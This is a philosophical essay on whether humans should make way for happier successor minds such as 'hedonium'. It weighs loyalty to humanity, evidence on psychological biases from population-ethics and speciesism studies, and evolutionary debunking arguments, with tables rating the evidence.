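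McMahan was writing about animals, but his distinction between helping and harming also applies to humanity's possible successors. It means loyalty to humans wouldn't justify killing a billion digital minds with interests like ours to free some electricity. Loyalty could more easily justify rescuing the humans first, or declining to build the minds at all. The distinction also protects humans. If the reason not to kill a person doesn't depend on sharing her species, the aliens have that reason too, even if they owe humans no loyalty.

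Grau draws on philosophers such as Cora Diamond to defend an idea of being human that goes beyond biology. Savulescu had called species membership arbitrary because it depends on genes or the ability to interbreed. He imagined discovering that half of the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon, and thought that we wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees, but thinks this shows only that the moral idea of a human being was never a biological one. In his view, it grew out of the ways people live with and respond to each other, long before anyone knew about genes.

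Some of these responses have little to do with rationality or sentience. As Diamond pointed out, people don't eat their dead, although a corpse has no mental powers. Savulescu had argued that people stop valuing human beings who have lost their mental powers, and his evidence was that doctors sometimes remove their feeding tubes. Grau doubts that removing a tube shows this, and the patients' families usually want a funeral. Holding funerals and not eating the dead are good evidence that people value being human in itself, but weaker evidence that they are right to. McMahan has suggested that such practices might need to change.

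Even if Grau is right, the thicker idea of humanity doesn't clearly exclude machines. If silicon people who had always lived among us would count as human, then digital minds that grew up in human families, told human jokes and mourned human friends might too. Loyalty to humanity in this sense would be a strong reason not to let hedonium replace us, but a much weaker reason not to let such descendants gradually take our place.

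### What loyalty can't settle

Williams and Savulescu disagree partly about what a reason is. Drawing on Williams's other writings, Grau explains his view that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them. Their motivations include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as desires, and they may come to care about new things as they deliberate. Savulescu thinks some reasons don't depend on a person's motivations. In his view, the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whether or not they could ever be brought to care.

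Savulescu objects that on Williams's view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that this overlooks how much deliberation might change what the parents care about. But Williams must still accept that if no amount of sound deliberation could make them care, they would have no reason to look after their children, and many people will find this hard to believe.

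Even if Savulescu is right about reasons, it doesn't follow that humans should make way for happier beings, because, as Grau points out, there could also be reasons to care about humanity that don't depend on anyone's motives. Williams's view doesn't always favour the resisters either, because on his view a collaborator who cares more about impartial happiness than about her own species may have most reason to help the aliens.

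The two views differ most clearly over someone who understands how happy the successors would be, thinks about it carefully, and still can't be moved to give up anything for them. On Savulescu's view, this person may be ignoring a strong reason to make way, while on Williams's view he has no such reason, and others can only try to change what he cares about or use force.

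## Which biases might make us undervalue such outcomes?

Someone might not want to make way for happier successors because he doesn't care about their happiness, or because he has misjudged how much of it there would be. Several biases could cause that misjudgement. Psychologists have good evidence that people have some of these biases, but much less evidence that they affect what people think about replacing humanity.

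### Imagining life in each world

Huemer thinks people undervalue huge populations of barely good lives partly because they imagine living in such a population and in a smaller, happier one, and ask which they would prefer. Almost anyone would rather be ecstatic than barely content, so the smaller population seems better. But this preference depends only on how good one life would be. It ignores the millions of people who would exist only in the larger population, and the dispute is about whether those people matter.

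Hedonium may be even harder to judge this way. A woman who imagines becoming a minimal mind has to imagine losing her memories, her friends and her plans. Those losses are a good reason for her not to want the change, but a mind that never had these things wouldn't miss them.

One way to make people consider the number of people in each world, which Huemer credits to Tännsjö, is to have them imagine a gamble. They can have a guaranteed life at welfare level 3 in Huemer's huge world Z, or a 1% chance of a life at level 100 in the small, happy world A and a 99% chance of ceasing to exist. Many people who think A is better would probably take the guaranteed life. But they might do so because they fear death, in which case their choice would reflect a different bias.

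Huemer cites no experiments on this bias. The closest evidence is Weijers's finding that people were more willing to choose an experience machine for a stranger than for themselves. A critic can also reply that imagining a life from the inside is a normal way to find out how good it is. A father who imagines his daughter's days at two schools before choosing one isn't being selfish.

### Large numbers

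Nobody can picture a billion people, and trying to feels much like trying to picture a million. Huemer observes that most of us would be hardly more excited by the promise of a billion years of some pleasure than by a million. Our feelings about an imagined world depend heavily on how happy each inhabitant is and very little on how many there are, so we would tend to favour small, happy populations even if numbers mattered enormously.

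The best-known evidence for this insensitivity to scale comes from William Desvousges and colleagues, in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). They asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some people read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only a tenth more when the number of deaths was a hundred times higher.

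People may have been naming a donation to a good cause rather than a price per bird, and their household budgets don't grow with the number of birds in danger. But even if they were making a mistake, it differs from the one that defenders of hedonium need to show. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, points out that such studies compare more of a harm with less of the same harm. Everyone can agree that it is worse for 200,000 birds to drown than for 2,000, but it doesn't follow that enough minor harms are worse than one terrible harm, or that enough simple pleasures are better than a human life.

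Vinding also argues that people underestimate intensity, because someone who is comfortable can't grasp how bad extreme suffering is. Jacobo Timerman, who survived torture, described its pain as "without points of reference". This bias might be stronger than the one about numbers and work in the opposite direction. It helps Vinding defend the view that no amount of mild discomfort is as bad as extreme suffering. It is less helpful to critics of hedonium, because if minimal minds felt a bliss beyond anything humans have felt, people would probably underestimate both how many minds there were and how good each one felt.

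*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides a closer test in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 213 Americans compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at happiness level 100, the top of the scale, with larger civilisations of less happy people. The researchers asked some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller civilisation was definitely better) to 7 (the larger one was definitely better), where 4 meant that the two were equally good.

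| Larger civilisation | Its total happiness, compared with the smaller one | Average rating, gut reaction | Average rating, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times as much | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times as much | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times as much | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times as much | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times as much | 2.91 | 3.55 |

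Lowering each person's happiness from 90 to 50 moved the ratings by about two points, while making the larger civilisation ten thousand times bigger moved them by less than a third of a point. Huemer predicts this pattern, and here it appears in a comparison between populations rather than in an offer to save birds. But people who think that only average happiness matters would also ignore population size, and on their view they would be correct to do so.

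People who reflected gave the larger civilisation a higher rating in every row, which is some evidence, though not strong, that gut reactions undervalue numbers. The instructions told them not to follow their first reaction blindly, and some may have taken this as a hint that their first reaction was wrong. Even after reflection, they tended to prefer 1,000 extremely happy people to a billion fairly happy ones.

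Some participants may not have understood the question. In another of these experiments, only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 people at 40 have the same total happiness. Reinstein, summarising two evaluations of the study for The Unjournal, quotes an evaluator who asks whether the answers were meaningful moral intuitions or "merely random behavior". Random answers seem unlikely, since participants, including those who did the arithmetic correctly, strongly preferred the civilisation with the higher average. The evaluator's other objection, that an average of many people's views may be nobody's actual view, is harder to answer.

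Large numbers do sometimes affect people's judgements. Caviola and colleagues also asked people to choose between two equally happy, or equally unhappy, civilisations, one ten times the size of the other. The preference for the smaller unhappy civilisation grew stronger as both civilisations got bigger. With happy civilisations, people preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. Some mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. People who picture hedonium as a crowd might also mistakenly count overcrowding against it.

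### Can we trust any intuition about large numbers?

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, argues against some philosophers' conclusion that we should ignore our intuitions about very large numbers altogether. The argument compares one person suffering two years of excruciating torture with a vast number of others each suffering a very mild hangnail pain for one minute. Many people feel that the torture is worse, however many hangnails there are.

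Pummer accepts that we can't imagine billions of years of hangnail pain, but thinks we can work out how we would judge it if we could. We can compare the torture with a total of four years of hangnail pain, then eight, sixteen and so on up to 128, which he thinks we can imagine, for example by picturing 128 people who each have the pains for a year. If some number of hangnails would seem worse than the torture, we should become less confident that the torture is worse as we get closer to that number. Many people don't become less confident, so Pummer infers that they would probably still think the torture was worse if they could imagine any number of hangnails.

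Using the same method in the other direction doesn't support the opposite conclusion. Ten thousand hangnail pains may seem worse than one second of torture, and 20,000 worse than two seconds, but Pummer says that many people lose confidence in such judgments once the torture lasts for minutes or hours.

Pummer's argument is weakest where it claims that confidence would fall early enough for people to notice. You can be just as sure that a car weighs more than 128 grains of sand as that it weighs more than four, although enough sand would weigh more than the car. Pummer could answer that weights obviously add up and minor pains might not, but then his argument depends on whether minor pains add up to something worse than torture, which is what people's intuitions were supposed to help us decide.

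Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also rejects the case for ignoring these intuitions about large numbers. He considers people's insensitivity to scale when they name prices, their weakening response as more lives are lost, the limits of the brain's number systems, and people's greater sympathy for single victims than for groups. He finds none of this evidence convincing. He seems right that we shouldn't ignore *every* such intuition, but we could still give them somewhat less weight, as the experiments by Caviola and colleagues suggest we should.

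The source of the problem may be extreme trade-offs rather than large numbers. Jacobsson's bachelor's thesis, *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases* (2019), discusses Johan Gustafsson's proposal that such trade-offs mislead us whether or not the numbers are large. For example, many people would prefer one life at welfare level 100 to 200 lives at level 1, even though 200 people is few enough to fit in a lecture hall. Jacobsson objects that Gustafsson would need to explain why our judgements about such cases are so systematic if they are unreliable.

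### Small amounts and barely good lives

People also underestimate how much small amounts add up. In a 1978 study that Huemer cites, people were more willing to wear seat belts when researchers told them the risk of injury over a lifetime instead of on each trip. He also asks readers to imagine folding a sheet of paper, a thousandth of an inch thick, in half fifty times. The result would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.

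The seat belt example is the better comparison because happy lives add up rather than double. If thickness is only added, fifty such sheets make a stack just a twentieth of an inch thick.

Huemer thinks the same bias explains why many people believe that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. If they were right, he argues, one death would also be worse than any amount of inconvenience, and we should drastically lower the speed limit to save lives. Few people want that. But a driver could accept the current limit, taking a small risk for her own convenience, and still consistently refuse to let a stranger die so that other people can avoid headaches.

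According to partial aggregation, many smaller harms can outweigh a somewhat larger one, but not a vastly larger one. For example, a thousand broken legs might be worse than one death, but no number of headaches would be. Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* reports three experiments with 383 people, which found that such intuitions are widespread. People might have these intuitions because they are bad at adding small amounts, or because some harms really are too minor to count against a life.

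Huemer also worries that people can't tell a barely good life from a slightly bad one. Real lives mix so many good and bad things that someone could easily mistake a life with a welfare level of −1 for one with a level of 2. Simplifying the example doesn't help much, because readers then imagine being bored, as they do with the oyster's life.

The experiment about 1,000 extremely happy people provides a little evidence for this. Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 of their 622 recruits for misunderstanding level 0, which the scale described as neither good nor bad. Ninety-six of them thought that someone at level 0 would feel extremely unhappy. Another 46 thought that such a person would feel extremely happy, so some were probably just careless. But if people mistake neutral lives for miserable ones, they may well make the same mistake about barely good lives. This could affect judgements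 about a universe of mild contentment, but not about one in which every mind is ecstatic.

### People who don't exist yet

Huemer thinks people also undervalue those who might exist, compared with those who already do. He imagines a couple, Jon and Mary, deciding whether to have a third child. The child would have a good life but would make the parents slightly worse off. A friend says it would be better not to have the child, which sounds reasonable, but they have her anyway. Twenty years later, everything has gone as expected, and the friend repeats the judgment, saying it would have been better if their daughter Sally had never been born.

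Most people would find the second remark outrageous. But it is just the first remark in the past tense, so either both are true or neither is. Huemer thinks both are false, and that the first seems reasonable only because it is hard to sympathise with someone who doesn't exist yet. This bias would affect judgements about hedonium, because its minds, unlike the humans, don't exist yet.

A critic could say that the bias affects the later judgement instead. By then Jon and Mary love Sally, and she is sitting at the table. Someone might think the family would have been slightly better off without her and still be furious with the friend for saying so.

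Experiments suggest that most people give some weight to those who might exist. Caviola and colleagues describe a study by the economist Dean Spears that asked participants about a couple considering another child. Nearly 75% thought the child's possible suffering and possible happiness were both morally relevant, while only 15% thought just the suffering was. In one of Caviola's own experiments, people rated the effect of adding one happy person to a world, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better. The average was 5.64 for an empty world and 4.74 for a world that already had ten billion people.

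But adding the new person in this experiment required no sacrifice from anyone. People can think it is good to create a happy person and still give that person's happiness far less weight than an existing person's. The experiment doesn't measure how much participants would give up for people who don't exist yet, and making room for hedonium would require humans to give up everything.

### Favouring humans

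People might also undervalue other minds simply because they aren't human. To test for this speciesism, researchers need to separate it from the belief that humans are cleverer or can suffer more.

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) reviews several experiments that try to do this. In one, 918 people imagined a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless scientists developed a vaccine by infecting and killing ten healthy individuals of the same species. Participants rated killing the ten from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), and the average was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs. When asked how many lives would have to be at stake to justify it, 65% said no number of humans would be enough, but only 25% said the same about pigs.

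Intelligence didn't explain the difference. When 103 people considered either chimpanzees or humans with severe cognitive impairments, whom the researchers described as less capable than the chimpanzees, the averages were 6.72 for the chimpanzees and 3.64 for the humans. The capacity to suffer didn't explain it either. People thought it was worse to kill patients in a permanent vegetative state, who could feel nothing, than to kill puppies, though the gap was smaller (3.10 for the patients and 3.80 for the puppies). They may have been thinking of the patients' families or earlier wishes.

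Children favour humans much less than adults do. In an experiment with 224 adults and 249 children aged six to ten, 61% of the adults would save one human instead of 100 dogs, while 71% of the children would save the dogs. More than a third of the children would save one dog instead of one human. The children rated the intelligence and feelings of humans and animals much as the adults did. Kahane and Caviola suggest that children come to value humans more as they grow up and try to justify eating meat. Another explanation is that adults better understand what a death means to a person's family and how much of a life it cuts short.

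In a group of 257 people, speciesism also had a correlation of 0.32 with racism and 0.41 with sexism. Caviola's *The Psychology of Speciesism* reports that people who score higher on speciesism tend to score lower on empathy and open-minded thinking. But a correlation of 0.32 means that differences in racism account for only about a tenth of the differences in speciesism. Many people who favour humans aren't racists, and an association with prejudice doesn't show that an attitude is itself a prejudice.

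The experiments are good evidence that people favour humans over animals because they are human, but they don't show what people would think of minimal minds. Most of the experiments are also about killing or rescuing, so they don't show which *outcome* people think is better.

People may also be favouring persons, meaning any beings with abilities such as self-awareness and planning. *The Speciesism Debate* describes Kagan's suggestion that such a view, "personism", might be defensible. The vegetative patients are hard to explain this way, unless it matters that they were once persons. If most people are personists, they might accept a sophisticated digital mind as an equal while still giving a minimal mind little weight.

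### How people regard artificial minds

Surveys suggest that many people take the feelings of artificial minds seriously but don't want anyone to build such minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 national survey, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%.

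These results don't show that people undervalue artificial minds. Someone might support a ban because she fears the machines would be dangerous, or because she cares about them and expects their owners to treat them badly. To find evidence of bias, researchers would have to ask people whether a machine's pleasure counts for less than the same pleasure in a human.

Minimal minds might get less sympathy than the systems people imagine when they answer such surveys. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* reports that people treat nonhuman beings better when they attribute human characteristics to them. A chatbot can talk about its feelings and a robot can have a face, but a minimal mind would have no face or language.

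### Keeping things as they are

Status quo bias, De Brigard's explanation for his experience-machine results, also affects everyday choices. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large bar of chocolate, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, but because the gifts were random, about half should have wanted to swap. This bias could make people favour a world with humans in it simply because it is the one they have.

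In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. A person who says yes has to explain why the present amount happens to be about right. Otherwise, they may favour it only because it is the present amount.

Suppose a woman thinks it would be bad for people to have slightly simpler minds and more pleasure, as a first step towards hedonium. She can then ask whether slightly more complex minds and less pleasure would be good. If she thinks this would also be bad, she needs to explain why evolution, which doesn't select for good lives, produced the best balance between complexity and pleasure. She might answer that human relationships and institutions have grown up around the minds people have now. Bostrom and Ord accept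 such answers if there is a good argument for them. If she has no answer, the test gives her a reason to reconsider only small changes, because the best balance could still be very far from hedonium.

She can also reverse the scenario. Suppose hedonium already fills the universe, and she could create eight billion humans by dismantling a galaxy of minimal, blissful minds. If she would refuse to do this and would also refuse to replace humans with hedonium, her answers may reflect a bias towards whatever already exists. A constraint on killing would explain them equally well, at least if the blissful minds count as individuals whom it is wrong to kill.

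A better test would be to ask her which population she would create in an empty universe. Nobody would have to die, and neither population would be the status quo. In the experiments on civilisations, people similarly chose which of two civilisations should come into existence. They still tended to prefer a small, very happy population to a much larger, less happy one, so status quo bias doesn't fully explain that preference. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with humans and minimal minds.

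### The wish to go on existing

Metzinger thinks existence bias is the deepest human bias. In his view, evolution made survival the default goal in almost every uncertain situation, even when surviving isn't rational or in a person's own interest. He compares the bias to what the Buddha called *bhava-tanhā*, the craving for existence. This bias could make us overestimate how good our lives are and reject any argument for human extinction, however good.

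People do try hard to stay alive, but Metzinger supports his claim with an account of evolution, not with experiments. That account is incomplete, because natural selection favours leaving descendants, and parents sometimes die to save their children. Wanting to stay alive is also different from wanting humanity to continue, since someone might fight for a last week of life without caring what happens in a thousand years.

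In a study described in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 143 of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad, and the other 40 said it wouldn't. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51. If people simply had a blind drive to keep humanity going, we wouldn't expect their view of extinction to depend on how good they thought the future would be. But people who are attached to humanity might also be more hopeful about its future, so the correlation doesn't rule out a bias.

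Whether existence bias is an error depends on what it makes someone believe or want. Suppose a man is dying of a painful disease and wants to live because he falsely expects the pain to stop. He is mistaken and might change his mind if his doctor told him the truth. A woman with the same disease knows how much pain is coming, but wants to live long enough to see her daughter graduate. She isn't mistaken about the facts, and staying alive is part of what she values.

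Metzinger doesn't believe there are moral truths, so he can't say that a woman who wants to live has missed one. He could say that her wish conflicts with something she cares about more, such as avoiding pain. But if she has thought about both and still prefers to live, it is unclear why her dislike of pain should count as a value and her wish to live as a bias, since evolution produced both.

Existence bias is also less relevant to hedonium than to Metzinger's story. His machine concludes that non-existence is in the interest of future conscious beings, so anyone who disagrees may be mistaken about what is good for those beings. Bostrom's machine would kill people who could have had long and happy lives, and they would be right to think that dying was bad for them. Their wish to live could still make them overestimate how much their own lives matter compared with everyone else's, but that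 would be ordinary self-partiality rather than a failure to see that they would be better off dead.

Here are rough ratings of the evidence for each bias:

| Bias | Evidence that people have it | Evidence that it affects judgements about replacing humans |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining ourselves in each world | Moderate, since people choose differently for themselves and for strangers | Weak, with no direct test |
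| Insensitivity to large numbers | Strong | Moderate, since a vastly larger population barely changed people's ratings, though on some theories it shouldn't |
| Underestimating small amounts that add up | Moderate for risks | Weak, because it is disputed whether enough small goods can outweigh a great one |
| Misjudging barely good lives | Weak | Weak, and irrelevant if the minds are blissful |
| Favouring people who already exist | Mixed, since most people also value creating happy people | Weak, because the experiments involved no sacrifice |
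| Favouring humans | Strong for humans over animals | Weak to moderate, since the experiments concern animals and mostly killing |
| Undervaluing artificial minds | Weak, since people may oppose building them for other reasons | Weak |
| Status quo bias | Strong | Weak to moderate, because a constraint on killing can explain the same answers |
| Existence bias | Strong that people want to survive, weak that this distorts their judgement | Weak, and the wish to live may be a value |

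## Does finding a bias give us reason to accept the conclusion?

Even if bias explains why people recoil from hedonium, it doesn't follow that hedonium is better than it looks. If a smoke alarm goes off every hour whatever happens, its noise is no evidence of a fire, but discovering the fault doesn't show that the house is safe.

### What a debunking argument can achieve

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified by pointing to what caused it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives it two premises. The first is that some process explains why a person holds the belief, and the second is that this process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't tend to lead people to the truth. For example, someone who decides whether to believe a rumour by tossing a coin isn't justified in believing it, at least once she remembers how she decided.

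Showing that a belief has a cause doesn't discredit it, since every belief has one. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, it wouldn't refute Marx, because he gave reasons for his views and readers can check them. Debunking does the most damage when people can only say that something seems wrong to them. A man who says only that hedonium is horrible is therefore more vulnerable to debunking than a woman who says that nobody has the right to kill her, though she is vulnerable too if that belief rests on the same horror.

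This example uses invented numbers to show how much a successful debunking argument can change. Suppose that, leaving aside how people react to it, there is a 20% chance that the hedonium universe would be a good outcome. Suppose also that people would reject it 90% of the time if it were bad and 50% of the time if it were good. Out of 100 such proposals, 20 would be good, and people would reject 10 of those. They would also reject 72 of the 80 bad ones. Of the 82 rejected proposals, 10 would be good, so people's rejection lowers the chance that the hedonium universe is good from 20% to about 12%.

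Now suppose that bias makes people reject good proposals 90% of the time as well. They would reject 18 good ones and 72 bad ones. The chance that a rejected proposal is good would then be 18 out of 90, or 20%, the same as before it was rejected.

| Rejected if good | Rejected if bad | Chance that it is good, once people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 12% |
| 80% | 90% | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
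| 95% | 90% | 21% |

Debunking people's rejection of hedonium removes evidence against it but adds none in its favour. Their rejection would raise the chance that hedonium is good above 20% only if they were *more* likely to reject it when it was good than when it was bad, as in the last row. None of the biases in the previous section has that effect. Huemer makes the same distinction about incest. A man who learns that his culture or genes gave him the intuition that incest is wrong has a reason to rely on it less, but no evidence that incest is permissible.

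Going from 12% back to 20% is still a real change, and anyone who had treated the horror as strong evidence should make it. They should go above 20% if the same horror had already lowered their starting figure. That possibility is hard to rule out, because nobody can arrive at a figure like 20% without consulting some moral intuitions.

If everyone inherited the same reaction, their wide agreement doesn't help to justify it. As Parfit points out in a passage that Kahane quotes, they would have the reaction whether or not it was justified.

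### Distrusting some intuitions and keeping others

The best-known debunking arguments in ethics come from Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene, who direct them at intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. The arguments start from two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But most think it is wrong to stop the trolley by pushing a very large man off a bridge, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

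Greene scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. According to Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, the results suggest that people react more emotionally to the push, which may be why they judge it differently. Greene's explanation is that our ancestors lived with close-up violence long enough to evolve a strong aversion to it, but ways of killing at a distance are too recent for us to have evolved a similar one. Singer says it makes no moral difference that someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago. Greene concludes that theories built around constraints are "a kind of moral confabulation", a story that people make up to justify their feelings.

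Singer doesn't think this undermines impartial benevolence. Evolution can explain why people care about their relatives and about those who return favours, but caring equally about every stranger doesn't help anyone leave more descendants. He therefore thinks utilitarianism rests on a rational intuition that evolution didn't produce. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued similarly for utilitarianism over egoism, since evolution easily explains why people think their own good matters most.

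Kahane replies with the example of a man who longs to count all the blades of grass in his back garden. A friend points out that his garden isn't special, so if he should count any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Similarly, if people's concern for their own children is suspect because it came from evolution, it is still suspect when extended to every sentient being.

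Singer could answer that we often use reason to extend an evolved ability beyond the purpose it evolved for. Our ancestors may have learned to count so that they could keep track of food, and nobody doubts number theory because of that. But as Huemer notes, evolution would have favoured accurate factual beliefs, since an animal that is wrong about where the predators are soon dies. It would have favoured beliefs about what is worth pursuing if they led to more offspring, whether or not they were accurate. So mathematicians were extending an ability that was already reliable, while the concern for children may not have been reliable to begin with.

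Greene's own example can also support opposite conclusions. He asks whether we can in good conscience ignore starving children far away merely because, through an accident of evolution, their suffering doesn't move us. Kahane points out that caring about nearby children is an accident of evolution too. Someone who wants to be consistent could care about all children or about none. Nearly everyone would choose to care about all of them, but to do so they have to trust some evolved concern for others.

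Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that Greene and Singer face a dilemma. They may mean that intuitions against maximising are unreliable because they are emotional or evolved, but this doesn't distinguish those intuitions well enough from the ones they want to keep. Or they may mean that these intuitions respond to something irrelevant, such as whether the killer touches the victim. But they need a moral intuition to know that touch is irrelevant, and then the brain scans add nothing to the argument.

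This seems right about the scans, but the second argument can still succeed without them. If a man found that he objected to killings only when the killer wore a red hat, he would have good reason to distrust his objections. Greene (2010) called Berker's critique thoughtful in his working notes, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, but it didn't change his mind about the general project. Greene (2014) still held, in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism.

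Killoren doubts that an emotional origin is enough to discredit an intuition. Many people feel disgust when they watch open-heart surgery, and their disgust is no evidence that surgery is wrong. But it doesn't usually lead them to think the surgeon is doing something wrong, whereas their emotional reaction to pushing the man off the bridge does produce a moral intuition. The two emotions must differ somehow, and the one that produces moral intuitions might be a better guide to what is wrong.

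The argument about close-up violence doesn't fit hedonium well, even if it works for trolley cases. If it explained the objection to hedonium, people should mind much less when the killing is remote and impersonal, as it would be if a machine turned everyone into hedonium. But the objection doesn't seem to depend on whether the machine kills people up close or from a distance. To debunk the objection, defenders of hedonium need to appeal to one of the other biases.

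### Can the debunking stop there?

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution threatens every belief about value if moral realism is true. People almost everywhere think that their own survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. We would expect natural selection to encourage these beliefs, since creatures that thought the opposite would run off cliffs and attack their young. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, but thinks the outline is secure enough to support her argument.

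Realists then have to say how this pressure relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, forming beliefs under its influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Street argues that careful reflection can't be relied on to correct these beliefs, because people can only assess some beliefs about value by using others, and evolution has shaped those too.

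A realist could instead claim that natural selection favoured people who could see the moral truth. Street thinks this is bad science, because there is a simpler explanation. A Venus flytrap closes on insects because this helps it survive. Similarly, the belief that children matter led our ancestors to look after theirs, and it would have done so whether or not it was true.

She takes this as a reason to reject realism, not to stop believing anything about value. Kahane observes that arguments debunking only some beliefs about value share a premise with the argument debunking all of them, which is that evolution doesn't track the truth about value. So a realist who wants to debunk only the resistance to hedonium has to explain why evolution has distorted the belief that humanity should survive but not the belief that happiness should increase.

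Street asks what people would believe if they had evolved more like social insects, with a strong drive to serve the community and little interest in their own survival. Such people might be much more willing to die for the greater good and consider us absurdly selfish. But they could be just as horrified as we would be by a plan to replace the colony with minimal minds. Neither reaction would be evidence about hedonium if evolution alone explained it.

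The selective debunker can still reply that evolution has influenced some beliefs more than others. Kahane finds it extremely implausible that evolution straightforwardly explains all moral beliefs, because they vary so much between cultures. If we can roughly tell how strongly evolution has affected each belief, we can reduce our confidence in each accordingly. We would then probably lose more confidence in the belief that humans must survive than in an abstract principle about adding up benefits. Huemer agrees, since our ancestors presumably didn't spend much time on abstract principles, and natural selection had little chance to shape opinions about them. This gives the selective debunker some support, but much less than Singer and Greene want. Kahane thinks that if such arguments work at all, they will force us to revise our values far more radically than a move to utilitarianism would.

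All these arguments also work only if there is a moral truth that people can miss. Kahane notes that they have no force against someone who thinks values come from human attitudes.

### Is the belief that pleasure is good any safer?

Animals that enjoyed eating and hated being burned left more descendants than animals that didn't, so we would expect people to believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad even if neither were true. Kahane thinks evolution can explain these beliefs at least as easily as it can explain beliefs about helping others. The beliefs about pleasure and pain also have little else to support them, since it is hard to think of a more basic principle that would imply pain is bad.

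De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that people know the value of pleasure and pain directly, by experiencing them. Evolution may explain why fire hurts, but a man with his hand in the fire doesn't need an evolved theory to know that the pain is bad. Street rejects a realist account of why pain is bad. Some realists reply that they never claimed pain's badness was independent of how the sufferer feels, because a sensation is only painful if the person feeling it dislikes it.

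De Lazari-Radek and Singer's answer is plausible, and it may protect the belief that pleasure is good for whoever feels it. But the hedonium argument also depends on claims that someone doesn't learn by enjoying a warm bath: that pleasure is the *only* thing good in itself, that her pleasure can be added to a stranger's, and that enough pleasure would justify killing the stranger.

Hedonists sometimes try to show that only pleasure is good in itself by debunking people's belief in the value of everything else. Kahane cites Roger Crisp's suggestion that people value accomplishment apart from pleasure because early societies that valued it did better than those that didn't. Suppose similar explanations work for friendship and knowledge. By the same reasoning as in the table, they would remove people's evidence that friendship is good in itself without showing that it isn't. Someone who was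 95% sure that friendship is good in itself might become only 50% sure. She would still have good reason to think that a universe without friends might lack something important.

### Huemer's five tests

Nobody can do ethics without some intuitions, so the useful question is which to revise. Huemer proposes five tests. A "yes" on any of them counts in favour of revising an intuition, though none is decisive. He thinks the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion gets a "yes" on all five. The table below applies his tests to two intuitions about hedonium, one about the outcome and one about the act.

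| Test | "The hedonium universe wouldn't be better" | "It would be wrong to kill everyone to create it" |
|---|---|---|
| Does it conflict with other firm and widely shared intuitions? | Partly, with impartiality and adding up benefits, but mainly if pleasure is nearly all that matters | No, since few people think they must always produce the best outcome |
| Could biases or mistakes plausibly explain it? | Yes, though there is little direct evidence | Yes, with the same reservation |
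| Do several independent arguments count against it? | Not clearly, since most of them rely on the total view | No, since they all need a duty to maximise |
| Is it a bare intuition, without support from others or a good theory? | No, since cases like the deceived husband and the oyster support it, though the theories are disputed | No, since it fits what people think about killing in many other cases |
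| Does a natural theory explain the opposite view? | Yes, total hedonistic utilitarianism | Yes, the same theory |

Both intuitions get a clear "yes" on only two of the five tests, and those two are easy to satisfy. The intuition that it is wrong to torture puppies satisfies them too. A critic could say that evolution made people sympathetic to anything with big eyes, and egoism gives a simple explanation of why torturing puppies might be permissible. Neither point should change anyone's mind about whether torturing puppies is wrong.

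The intuition about the outcome would be harder to defend if the digital minds had friends and knowledge as well as pleasure. Hedonists and people who think other things also make a life good could then agree that the minds' lives were good, so the case against the intuition would no longer depend on one disputed theory of well-being. This change would have little effect on the intuition about killing, because overturning it would still require a duty to maximise.

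### Biases towards hedonium

People who accept the argument for hedonium may also be biased, for example by liking simple theories too much. Huemer, who generally trusts abstract principles more than reactions to particular cases, says the typical fault of such principles is overgeneralisation. People check a principle against the cases that come to mind first and forget unusual ones.

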